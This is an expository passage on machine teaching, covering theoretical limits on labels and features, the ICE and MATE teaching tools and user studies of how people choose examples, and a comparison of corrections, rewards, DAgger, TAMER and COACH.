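Suppose a pool contains 1,000 pages with lengths of 100, 200, 300 words and so on. Every second page is a recipe, starting with the shortest, and all the recipes, and no other pages, have an ingredient list. A nearest-neighbour learner needs only two labels if its single feature is 1 for pages with an ingredient list and 0 for the rest. If the teacher adds word count as a second feature, the learner will compare pages almost entirely by length, because word counts differ by at least 100 and the first feature differs by at most 1. The pages closest to a recipe in length are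 never recipes, so the teacher has to label all 1,000 pages.

A linear learner with the same two features needs three labels: those of the 100-word recipe, the 300-word recipe, and the 200-word page that isn't a recipe. That page's length is exactly halfway between those of the two recipes, so length doesn't help separate the classes, and the maximum-margin boundary depends only on the ingredient list.

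The error-driven protocol can increase the number of labels a nearest-neighbour learner needs. If the teacher adds the word count first, the learner can fit any labels she gives, because no two pages have the same length. She will never see a training error, so she will never be allowed to add the ingredient list and will have to label all 1,000 pages. With a linear learner, the same three labels would produce a training error, and she could then add the ingredient list. The restriction is much safer with a learner that can fit only simple functions.

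### What the limits assume

Meek and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the full range of examples, the concept's value on each one, and how the learner will respond to each label. They also assume that every label is correct.

They count every label as the same amount of work, and likewise every feature, but ticking a box beside a short page takes seconds, while writing a good list of ingredients may take many minutes. They also give no exchange rate between features and labels, so a teacher can't use their results to work out whether ten more labels would take less work than one more feature. Real teachers also choose worse examples than the ideal teacher, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that a program could coach them. The program doesn't have access to the teacher's threshold, but it can show how to teach a sample threshold of 0.3, using a negative example at 0.29 and a positive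 one at 0.31.

### When the teacher cannot choose the examples

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption that the teacher picks the examples, and count the mistakes the learner makes before it learns the concept. Examples arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order. The learner predicts a label for each one and cites an earlier example with that label as support. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and a feature that only one of the two examples has. In the paper's illustration, the learner classifies a horse as a zebra and points to a previous zebra, and the teacher replies that the new animal has no stripes. Bar Oz and colleagues say their use of "teacher" is unrelated to the machine teaching literature, but each reply closely resembles a correction with a reason.

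They prove that, for one class of problems, a learner that receives such features makes at most one mistake, while a learner that receives only labels can make any number. In Zhu's threshold example, whoever picks the numbers can keep choosing one inside the remaining gap and make a learner with only labels wrong every time. If the threshold is 0.37 and the teacher answers the first mistake with "this number is at least 0.37", the learner has the whole concept. This case is extreme because the feature is again the concept itself.

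Another of their results is closer to ordinary teaching. Suppose the concept consists of R groups of examples, each defined by at most M features that must all be present, and every other example gets a default label. The best learner then makes at most R × M mistakes. If a page counts as a recipe when it has both an ingredient list and measurement words, or both an oven temperature and a cooking time, there are two groups with two features each, so the learner makes at most four mistakes.

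Bar Oz and colleagues also show that for some problems, an algorithm can be guaranteed to make few mistakes when the feedback is always correct, but no algorithm can bring its extra mistakes toward zero as a share of all examples when the feedback is sometimes misleading.

### Neural networks

A limit such as |F| + 1 requires a list of features, but a neural network forms its own features during training. Some recent theory instead uses the number of directions in the input that matter for the task. A direction is a weighted combination of the input's measurements. An input may have thousands of measurements even though the right answer depends on only two or three combinations of them.

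In *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks*, Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026) study dataset distillation for two-layer networks. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples that have nearly the same effect on the network. If inputs have d dimensions and the answer depends on r directions, ordinary training needs on the order of d² examples. Kinoshita and colleagues prove that about r² artificial examples can replace the original data in the first phase of training, when the network finds the relevant directions. When r is 1, a single example can be enough. In a simulation with ten input dimensions, one distilled example worked for this phase, but a random example did not.

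This supports the idea that a well-chosen lesson can be far smaller than a random sample, and that its size depends more on the concept than on the input. But a person could not produce such a lesson by hand. To compute the artificial examples, the program needs the large training set and the network's starting weights, and it uses more computation than ordinary training. The network's output layer also needs its own training or stored weights.

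Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, study examples in the prompt, which change a model's answers without changing its weights. They analyse a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, after training it on many related tasks. Each task is to separate two overlapping clouds of points whose centres differ only within the same k of the d input dimensions. A learner that sees only the new task needs a number of examples proportional to d. The trained transformer needs a number roughly proportional to k, which is nearly the best possible even for a learner that knows the k dimensions in advance. If k is 10 and d is 1,000, the transformer needs about a hundredth as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

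The earlier tasks help the learner in much the same way as a human teacher's features, by showing which differences matter. Magen and Vardi's examples are random, so a teacher who chose examples well might need fewer. Their result does not cover a new concept that depends on something outside the k dimensions, and the network they analyse is much simpler than a language model with many layers.

In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with full-sized language models but do not prove a limit on how many examples are needed. Their teacher is a program that has the right answer to every training example and selects the examples on which the model's output is furthest from it. This cut fine-tuning time by roughly 13% across three models with about seven billion parameters each, and scores on mathematics and programming tests rose. In a separate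 experiment with an image model, accuracy in dividing a picture into its objects was 48.4 when the teacher always chose the examples with the largest errors, and 52.6 when it chose at random with a preference for large errors. Training time was almost the same.

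## The teaching tools and how people used them

The ideal teacher in machine teaching theory can see every example and predict how the learner will respond to each label. People using real tools see only the examples that they or the system find, and they usually have at best a rough idea of how the learner works. Simard's group built ICE (Interactive Classification and Extraction) to help people find examples quickly. Later studies tested how well people choose examples and features, and whether advice helps them.

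### A session with ICE

The teacher starts by choosing at least one feature and running a text query to find her first positive and negative pages. Once she has submitted some labels, ICE trains a model and scores the unlabelled pages. From then on, she can get new pages to label by searching again or through a form of active learning, in which the system picks them.

Search lets her use what she already knows about a rare concept before she has a model. Without it, she would have to label about ten million random pages to find a thousand book reviews. Once a model exists, active learning reduces the labeling further. The model scores nearly all pages close to zero, so ICE picks from pages with higher scores, such as those with a 70% to 80% predicted probability of being a book review. If those probabilities are accurate, about three in four of the pages she sees are reviews, and the others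 are errors that she can correct. This sampling misses reviews that the model scores near zero, so she has to find those with a query.

ICE fills in the model's prediction on each page it shows, so the teacher only changes the wrong ones. Simard and colleagues argue that this saves work and shows her where the model is weak. Seeing the prediction first could also lead her to accept a wrong answer she would not have given herself, much as the model's estimates seem to have swayed the people in Daee and colleagues' experiment. The ICE experiments did not test for this effect.

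Teachers can use standard features, such as the individual words on a page, or import models that other teachers built. They can also write their own word lists, which the ICE paper calls dictionaries, and edit them at any time. A teacher who types a few ingredients can ask the system to suggest more, drawn partly from the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages. The current features stay visible beside the pages, so teachers can see what information is available to the model.

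ICE has to be fast, since a teacher who waits an hour for each new model will go back to labelling in large batches. Training takes little computation because one person produces only a few hundred labels, but scoring the whole collection takes much more. Simard and colleagues kept the text of 35 million web pages in the memory of 35 machines, where a simple model could score all of them in about two seconds. ICE could then search those scores in under a quarter of a second. With a slower model, ICE lets the teacher keep working while it gradually replaces the old scores with new ones, and it rescores each page with the latest model before showing it to her. Simard and colleagues say the system can handle 100 million items or more, but their published speed tests used the 35 million pages.

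### What the ICE experiments measured

Team members put quite different amounts of work into the three classifiers they built with ICE. The cooking teacher, who got the best result, also worked longest. The mathematics teacher spent 5.4 hours on 588 labels and 66 features, and the video-games teacher spent 2.6 hours on 406 labels and 32 features. Video games were also the rarest topic, at 1.7% of pages, compared with 6.5% for mathematics and 8% for cooking. Each topic had only one classifier, so the effects of the topic, the teacher and the time cannot be separated.

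Simard and colleagues also trained models on the same labels but replaced the teachers' word lists with 10,000 common words and phrases. These models did better, so the teachers didn't need the lists for accuracy once they had their labels. But a model with 68 named features is much easier to read than one with 10,000. The teachers had also chosen their pages while working with the lists, and might have labelled less useful pages without them.

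All three teachers stopped when they thought they were done. The video-games teacher stopped first, although her model still missed more than half of the relevant pages. ICE's performance estimates could not show the errors on the "clans" pages, because the estimates were based on her own labels and she did not recognise those pages as relevant.

### From ICE to Cortana and LUIS

Several Microsoft business units used ICE. Simard and colleagues list web search, email classification and telemetry among its applications, and give most detail about Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. A member of the Cortana team with no machine-learning background took 135 minutes to build a classifier that recognises compliments, such as "Cortana, you are great". Williams, Lakshmiratan and Garcia Jurado Suarez (2015) also report that a non-expert built a model for Cortana in just over two hours, probably the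 same classifier, and describe its performance in the commercial service as excellent. Lakshmiratan and Garcia Jurado Suarez had both worked on ICE.

LUIS used a loop similar to that of ICE and PICL, but for short commands and questions. *Fast and Easy Language Understanding For Dialog Systems* (Williams, Kamal and colleagues, 2015) describes how a developer enters a few labeled example sentences and puts the resulting model online. LUIS then logs the sentences that users send, and the developer labels some of those too. Unlike an ICE teacher, who needs a large collection of pages before she starts, the developer collects sentences from her users. These sentences show what people really say to the program, but the first users have to use a model trained on only a few examples.

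### Whether people choose good examples

The clearest evidence on how people choose examples comes from outside Microsoft. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) reports four online experiments with 280 people in total. Each person taught one assigned concept to a simulated robot and stopped when they thought it had learned. Some received no advice on how to teach, and the others received instructions suited to the robot's learning algorithm. Everyone could test the robot at any time.

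In the first experiment, 160 people taught the robot to recognise a kind of cartoon face. An "angry" face, for example, had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth, and its other features did not matter. The robot kept every rule of this form that fitted the examples so far, and answered a test only when all those rules agreed. With 16 features, each with two possible values, four examples are enough to teach the angry face:

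| Example | Eyebrows | Mouth | The other 14 features | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | raised | down | any values | angry |
| 2 | raised | down | all reversed | angry |
| 3 | lowered | down | same as example 2 | not angry |
| 4 | raised | up | same as example 2 | not angry |

The first two faces have only the eyebrows and mouth in common, so the robot can rule out the other 14 features at once. The third face differs from the second only in its eyebrows, which shows that the eyebrows matter, and the fourth does the same for the mouth. In general, teaching a rule that depends on r of the n features takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if every feature matters.

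People without advice rarely taught like this. Many changed one feature at a time, which would be sensible with a human pupil who can't follow several changes at once. For the angry face, that method takes 15 positive examples instead of two. Of the 80 people without advice, 17 eventually gave enough information to identify the concept, and only one of them used the fewest possible examples. The other 63 stopped too early, which they could have discovered by testing the robot on more faces.

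The other 80 people received the steps in the table as written instructions. Of these, 41 identified the concept, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. The robot classified 82% of all possible faces correctly when its teacher had this advice and 39% when the teacher did not, measured after the number of examples an ideal teacher would have needed. The advised teachers also finished sooner. Most of their mistakes came in the negative examples, where they had to restore one feature before changing the next, and some said they lost track of which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that stores earlier examples, or a robot that asks about the features one by one after the teacher gives the first two faces.

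Sixteen of the people who were given no advice said they used tests as part of their strategy, giving the robot an example only when it answered "Not sure". They had arrived on their own at roughly the error-driven loop of machine teaching. It helped them choose informative examples, but Cakmak and Thomaz found it slow.

Exact instructions exist for few learners, so Cakmak and Thomaz tested a rule of thumb in the other three experiments. They told people to vary their positive examples as much as possible and to choose negative examples that were almost positive. For the faces, the 40 people who received this advice did better than people without advice but worse than people with the exact steps. Some of the 40 complained that they didn't know how many faces to show or when the task was over. When eight features mattered, the group took slightly longer than people without advice.

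The third experiment used 50 photographs, half of them of polar bears, and a nearest-neighbour learner that compared only colours. The advice improved accuracy after the first five examples, but by the end both groups had taught the learner almost perfectly, because 50 photographs are few enough to get through without advice. In the fourth experiment, people drew the Greek letter alpha and other letters with a mouse. The advised group's learners were still significantly more accurate at the end, and the group took less time on average.

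A good rule can also mislead a teacher who does not see examples the way the learner does, as happened with the polar bears. Several advised teachers picked a photograph of a panda as a near miss. A panda resembles a polar bear to a person, but this photograph was not close to the polar bears in colour. A photograph of a raccoon in the snow was much more useful. Cakmak and Thomaz had explained that the robot looked at colours, which helped people choose such pictures, but they still also used similarities that the robot could not detect.

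Cakmak and Thomaz describe earlier work in which Khan and colleagues found the same preference for obvious examples when people taught a threshold on a line. Most started at the two ends and worked inwards, and none began with the two examples closest to the threshold, which are the only two that Zhu's ideal teacher needs. Starting with easy examples suits some learners, so "poor" teaching here means poor for the learner in the experiment. The experiments also leave out much of machine teaching, because the participants did not have to work out the concept or invent features. In the faces task, the system highlighted the relevant features and supplied the labels.

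### What experienced teachers do

Wall and colleagues studied the fuller task, in which teachers find documents, label them and write features. They first watched six people from the group that had developed machine teaching, each with more than a year's experience. The six spent 35 minutes building a classifier for articles about film and television, using a tool called MATE and 90,000 news articles and blog posts. Two or three days later, each explained their decisions while watching a recording of the session.

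The teachers worked in phases. They usually searched by keyword for a few positive articles, drew random articles to find negative ones, and wrote some rough features. If the model's scores did not separate the two classes, they labelled articles with borderline scores. If the scores did separate them, they looked for articles that the model misclassified, often by switching between ways of finding articles. One way was to ask for articles that the model classified differently from a second model, which used individual words as features. At least one of the two models is wrong about each of these articles, so they are a good place to look for errors that the teacher's own features can't reveal.

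To repair an error, they wrote a feature to explain the right label. For instance, they might describe politics if the model had wrongly accepted a White House press release, or list film studios if it had wrongly rejected an article about them. Some then looked at other articles containing the new words to check that the feature meant what they intended.

These experts did not follow Algorithm 1 closely. None of the six dealt with every training error at once, and they generally tolerated errors on up to a fifth of their labels. They also added features whenever a good one came to mind, not only in response to an error. The people who knew the method best therefore worked in a way that was closer to Meek's open protocol than to the error-driven one, though a short session may have encouraged this.

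### Whether expert habits help beginners

Wall and colleagues then turned the experts' habits into short messages for beginners. One message told them to find ten positive articles by keyword search, and another told them to check ten articles that the model had accepted after every 50 labels. When a beginner was viewing an article that the model had wrongly rejected, a message suggested writing a feature that explained why it belonged. A researcher watched each session and sent the messages according to fixed rules, but the participants thought the software was sending them.

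Twenty-four beginners and three experts each had 45 minutes to build a classifier for travel articles. The beginners had first watched about 15 minutes of training videos and passed a quiz. Wall and colleagues measured the models by F1 score, which combines the share of travel articles a model finds with the share of its accepted articles that are about travel. A model that scores 24% on both has an F1 of 0.24.

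| Group | Average labels | Average features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners without messages | 64 | 12 | 0.22 |
| Beginners with messages | 72 | 11 | 0.24 |
| Experts | 91 | 11 | 0.29 |

The difference between the two groups of beginners could easily be due to chance. Beginners with messages rated the work as less mentally demanding, with a median of 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Wall and colleagues conclude that beginners can build models "comparable" to those of experts. The scores are close, but they are all low, and three experts are too few to show how large the usual gap is. Wall and colleagues point out that the groups might differ more after a longer session. A longer session would also show whether beginners can build a good model at all, which 45 minutes did not.

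Beginners had particular trouble with features. Many asked how to make a "negative" feature, one that counts against a label. In MATE a feature is a list of words, and the learner uses the labels to determine whether those words count for or against. Beginners who wrote more features tended to have worse models, with a correlation of −0.47 between the number of features and the F1 score. Wall and colleagues think extra features led to over-training. The cause could also run the other way, since a teacher whose model keeps making errors has more reason to add features.

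Beginners who saw no messages often paused once the model had fitted all their labels, because they didn't know what to do next. In Algorithm 1, the search for new errors begins at that point, but nothing on the screen suggested it. Others spent a long time on one activity, such as refining features, and one described writing features as a "word association game". The messages were meant to move people on from these habits, but some people found that the messages came too soon, before they had finished what they were doing.

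### Knowing when a model is good enough

Even among the six experts, who all said that testing was important, only one tested the model in the 35 minutes. To test it, the teacher draws ten articles that the model accepts and counts how many belong. If nine do, she becomes more confident, but she learns little about the articles that the model wrongly rejects. At the setting where the ICE video-games classifier missed 57% of the video-games pages, it would still have averaged eight out of ten on this test.

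In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) studied how people without machine-learning expertise build models for their own use. Many of them made a simpler mistake. They treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of performance, and as a result put models with serious problems into use. Accuracy is especially misleading for rare concepts. In the ICE collection, a classifier that rejected every page would have been 98.3% accurate on video games.

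A tool could help people decide when to stop teaching by estimating how many relevant examples the model misses, but someone would have to label examples that the model rejected. For a rare concept, nearly all of those labels would only confirm that the model was right. It is therefore harder for a designer to help people decide when to stop than to help them choose examples, where a few sentences of advice helped.

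### How people imagine the learner

How a teacher tries to correct an error depends on how she thinks the learner works. In 2019, Ramos, Ng and colleagues studied these beliefs in *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* by having researchers play the learner. Twenty people each spent 45 minutes teaching this simulated learner to label documents as being about business, food or both. They could use highlighters, tags and sticky notes, and the researcher told them what "the system" had or had not understood. If a teacher mentioned a "header", for instance, she might have to explain it in terms of font size or position on the page. In a second study, people taught an imaginary system to pick out things in photographs, such as a person riding a bicycle.

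The participants did not distinguish the algorithm that learns from the model that makes predictions. They tended to give the system rules, to define concepts and to correct errors. One rule was to label a document "food" if certain words appeared more than five times. They also wanted to mark some words as stronger evidence than others, and one participant said a certain set of words should set the system's confidence at 90%.

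Many also thought that a useful feature must belong to only one label. They listed meats for food and banks for business but rejected "money" as too general, even though they knew that a document could have both labels. A linear learner can give "money" a small weight for business, which other words can outweigh in a restaurant review, so a teacher who leaves out every word that occurs in both kinds of document may lose useful evidence.

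The researchers had invited people to give "concepts, relationships and/or rules", so it's not surprising that people gave rules. People may also have explained more than they would to software because a human was answering them in words. Still, the studies show a mismatch between how people teach and what real tools accept. MATE accepts labels and word lists but no rules, so a teacher who thinks "look at the title first" can't enter that rule. Ramos and colleagues suggest that a narrower language may be easier to learn but lets people express less.

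In *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*, Ng, Suh and Ramos use "knowledge decomposition" to mean identifying what one knows about a concept and expressing it in a form the learner can use. They treat it as a skill that tools should support. They observed people teaching a learner to classify text and proposed new tools based on the difficulties they saw. In 2020 work on interactive machine teaching, Ramos and colleagues built a complete teaching environment and watched people without machine-learning expertise use it, partly to study how to guide them. Both papers focus more on what teachers need than on how much a given aid improves their models.

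Other researchers have given interactive tools to people with particular jobs. Feng and McDonald (2023), in *Addressing UX Practitioners’ Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, asked 27 user interface designers to propose a machine learning application and let them train models with Teachable Machine, a simple tool from Google. In *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024), 14 instructors trained the software behind an automated maths tutor. Each taught it fraction arithmetic and a shortcut for squaring numbers that end in 5, by demonstrating the procedure and marking the software's work as right or wrong. The instructors could use the interface without special training and were willing to build tutors this way. The study mainly tested usability, so it doesn't establish whether teaching took them less time than another method would have.

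### Teaching compared with labelling for the same time

*Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* describes the aim of a teaching system as reducing the time a person spends teaching and the learner's error rate together. None of the studies described here tests this directly by having one group use the full method and another do ordinary labelling for the same number of hours, then comparing the models. The ICE experiments compare a few hours of teaching with a large set of existing labels, without a figure for how long those labels took. Cakmak and Thomaz compare teachers with and without advice, and so do Wall and colleagues.

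For very rare concepts, a rough calculation can partly replace the missing experiment. If labelling a page takes ten seconds, a person could label about 2,500 random pages in the seven hours that the cooking teacher spent. If she were looking for book reviews, which make up one page in 10,000, she would find an average of 0.25 reviews in that time. Any method that lets her search will do better, but that advantage comes from the search and isn't evidence about the value of features or corrections.

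With cooking, the same 2,500 random pages would include about 200 on the topic. A standard model trained on those labels might do worse than the ICE classifier, or it might do about as well without the teacher having to write 68 features. Labelling pages that an active learner selects would be an even stronger alternative, since it keeps part of ICE's advantage without the features. In a similar comparison, ICE's own models did better with individual words than with the teachers' lists, but the sessions that produced the labels also included the hours spent on those lists.

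## What a correction tells a model that a reward does not

A person can give a wrong answer a low score instead of correcting it, and let the learner search for a better one. This score is a reward signal, a number that rates an answer or a course of action without identifying a better alternative. Training on reward signals is called reinforcement learning. It requires less of the person than machine teaching does, because they don't need to know the right answer, but it leaves more work to the learner.

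### Four responses to one wrong answer

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer customers by sending them one of 1,000 help articles. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The model sends "How to descale a kettle", but the right article is "Refunds for damaged goods". The teacher could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | Example | What the teacher has to do | What the learner still has to guess |
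|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 out of 1 | See that the article is wrong | Which of the other 999 articles is right |
| Preference | "Returning a parcel" is better than "How to descale a kettle" | Read and compare two articles | Whether the better article is also the right one |
| Right answer | "Refunds for damaged goods" | Know the right article or find it | Which other messages should get this article |
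| Right answer with a reason | The same article, because the customer reports damage | Put into words what decided it | How far the reason extends, for example to a parcel that arrived late |

An experienced shop assistant who sees the descaling article probably knows at once what the customer should have received, so giving the right answer takes her little more effort than giving a score. Someone who started last week could tell that the article is wrong but might have to search for the right one. An assistant who states a preference between two answers doesn't have to use a scale consistently, but has to read a second answer. Giving reasons usually takes longest, and they help only if the model can use them, for instance through a feature for words such as "cracked", "broken" and "dented".

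If a correction gives the right answer without the reason, the model could learn a shortcut that produces that answer, such as sending the refund article to everyone who mentions a kettle.

When a concept has only two values, a right-or-wrong score gives the model as much information as a correction. If the recipe classifier accepts a page of numerical recipes and the teacher marks that output wrong, the correct label must be "not a recipe". The difference between a reward and a correction grows with the number of possible answers, so it is large for a language model, which can answer with practically any text.

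### The arithmetic for 1,000 answers

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each of the 1,000 articles is equally likely to be the right one, the correct label carries log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

Now suppose the learner picks an article at random and the teacher only marks it right or wrong. "Right" would also give the learner 10 bits, but it comes up once in 1,000 attempts. "Wrong" rules out a single article, which is worth about 0.0014 bits. The average is

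0.001 × log₂(1,000) + 0.999 × log₂(1,000/999) ≈ 0.011 bits

The label therefore carries almost 900 times as much information as the reward. A learner that never repeats a guess needs about 500 attempts on average to find the article.

A preference has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit of information. It may carry much less about which article is right, since both articles in the comparison are probably wrong.

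The label already settles which article the kettle message should get, so the reason is useful only for other messages. Suppose a yes-or-no concept depends on exactly one of 1,000 equally plausible features. Naming that feature gives the learner about 10 bits of information. Each label gives at most one bit, so the learner would need at least ten labels to identify the feature without the teacher's help.

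These figures assume the learner has no prior information about the answer. If it has already narrowed the choice to two equally likely articles, a label and a reward each provide one bit.

### The same gap in the training update

Most neural networks learn by gradient steps, which are small changes to their weights. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let y be the right answer. When the teacher supplies y, training moves the weights in the direction that raises log π(y) fastest, which is the supervised gradient ∇ log π(y).

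In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model draws an answer a from its own probabilities, receives a reward r(a), and moves the weights by r(a) × ∇ log π(a). This is the policy gradient. Its expected value is the average over all the answers the model might draw:

sum over a of π(a) × r(a) × ∇ log π(a)

If the reward is 1 for y and 0 for everything else, every term except one disappears, which leaves

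π(y) × ∇ log π(y)

The expected update from the reward therefore points in the same direction as the supervised update, but is multiplied by π(y), the probability that the model gives the right answer. If that probability is 1%, the update is a hundred times smaller on average. In a typical run of 100 attempts, 99 change nothing and one produces the full supervised step. The difference shrinks as the model improves, and is small by π(y) = 0.9.

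Many training methods reduce this effect by normalising the rewards. They draw a group of answers to the same question, subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected update in this calculation. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)), so in a large group the factor becomes √(p/(1 − p)) instead of p. At p = 0.01 that is about 0.1, so the update is about a tenth the size of the supervised one, rather than a hundredth. Normalising doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong, because the rewards are all equal. With 16 answers per group and p = 0.01, that happens 85% of the time.

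### Tasks with many steps

When a task takes many steps, a reward at the end doesn't show which steps led to it, which is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the learner gets each one right 90% of the time, and an attempt fails if any step is wrong. The learner will fail in 88% of its attempts, although it will get about 18 of the 20 steps right in the average failed attempt. A low reward for the whole attempt penalizes all 20 steps, including the correct ones.

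A teacher can avoid this problem by giving the right action at each step. The obvious way is to let an expert do the task, record what she does in each situation, and train the learner to copy her. The trouble is that the learner's own mistakes lead it into situations the expert never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, then over T steps

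learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

where each step costs between 0 and 1. The square appears because the learner has T opportunities to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T later steps. Some tasks really are this bad, so no one can prove a better limit for plain imitation in general.

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a learner to copy an expert's recorded examples. The learner then performs the task, and the expert gives the action she would have taken in each situation it reaches. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and lets it try again. After several rounds, the algorithm keeps the version that does best on validation. In an optional variant, the expert takes control for part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor learner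 doesn't collect too many useless situations.

With enough rounds and enough data in each, DAgger produces a learner for which

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε_N + a constant

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error ε_N is the lowest average error that any one function in the hypothesis space could achieve on the situations from all N rounds.

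For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra term for plain imitation is 10. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of u = 5, the term for DAgger is 0.5, plus the constant. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε_N covers the unusual situations that early learners got into as well as those the expert encounters. If that makes the error rate ten times higher, DAgger's term rises to 5. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

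Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A human expert supplied the correct steering for each image. More laps from the expert did not improve a learner trained only on those laps, because most were alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. Its learner almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

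A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The model trained only on the expert's own play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its examples never showed Mario standing next to one. DAgger's learners also got stuck there at first, but they learned to get free by training on what the expert would do in those moments.

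DAgger resembles machine teaching in that its examples come from the learner's own behaviour and every answer the expert gives stays in the training set. But the expert has to give an answer for every situation the learner encountered, including the many it handled correctly, whereas a machine teacher looks for errors.

### How people use praise and punishment

Reinforcement learning treats reward as a quantity to maximise, but people who give rewards may mean something else by them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people use praise as an incentive or as a message that an action was correct.

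Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house and stay off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", he will learn the route. If he wants as many biscuits as possible, he should walk back and forth along the path and never go in. The researchers call this loop a positive reward cycle.

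Suppose Fido needs four steps to reach the house. Each of the first three earns 0.5, entering the house earns 1 and ends the day, and a step backwards earns nothing. Going straight in earns 2.5. If Fido steps back and forward three times before entering, he takes ten steps and earns 4. His owner could remove the incentive to step back by deducting at least 0.5 for each backward step, or by rewarding him only when he enters the house.

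In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 virtual dogs take a single step on a small grid, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also judged which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer to nothing at all. Going by these judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. Many rewarded a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

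Another experiment tested whether people might do better as they watched a single dog learn. The dog improved over several days according to a fixed program, and participants slowly reduced their rewards. After two perfect days, a six-step loop back through the garden still earned the dog a positive total. After seven perfect days, that total was no longer clearly above zero, although participants were still rewarding the ordinary steps along the path.

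In the most direct test, 180 people trained simulated dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Some dogs ran algorithms that maximised reward. The others treated praise and scolding as messages about how to behave. They considered every possible way of behaving on the grid and gave more weight to those that fitted the feedback. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently learned to enter the house. The reward maximisers stayed on the path collecting praise instead. Their teachers did not give them less praise, and those whose dogs could plan ahead gave slightly more.

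In simulations, all the algorithms, including the reward maximisers, learned the task from a teacher who punished wrong steps and rewarded only the arrival, but people didn't reward that way. Ho's earlier thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, reported that some teachers noticed the problem and cut their rewards when the dog never acted at random. The 2019 paper found little evidence of this in an experiment with the same kind of dog.

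People seem to interpret punishment the same way when they receive it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho et al., 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### TAMER and COACH

Some algorithms for learning from human reward avoid Fido's problem by not adding up future rewards. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes a learner that builds a model of how its trainer gives rewards and picks the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. A TAMER dog next to the house would predict a biscuit for going in and none for stepping back, so it would go in. It would not follow the loop because it doesn't look beyond the next step.

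Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris. With a person giving the rewards, it averaged more than 50 lines per game by its third game, an order of magnitude faster than the best learners of the time that trained without a person. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone say they wanted methods that anyone who knows the task can use, whatever their programming skill. Simard had the same aim.

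The trainer has to guide every step of a short-sighted learner such as TAMER, which seeks only immediate reward. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) say that learners that seek long-term reward need less from the trainer when they work, but are harder to design. At that time, TAMER was still better at many complex tasks.

TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same situation always deserves the same reward. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people don't give feedback this way. They told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at its task, and showed it behaving accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same safe but slow route. On average, people praised the first step of that route when it was an improvement for the dog and scolded it when it wasn't. On a scale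 from −50 to 50, the average score was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

The advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning, behaves similarly. It is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner would do on average in that situation. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5. That advantage falls to about −5 once the learner nearly always takes the best one. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that treats a person's feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it in place of the reward in the policy gradient.

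They compared the two algorithms on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH applied each response to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, more weakly, to the actions before it. The effect of ordinary praise halved with every half-second further back. A special large reward affected actions going back several minutes. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave the large reward for the whole journey. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without a ball to follow.

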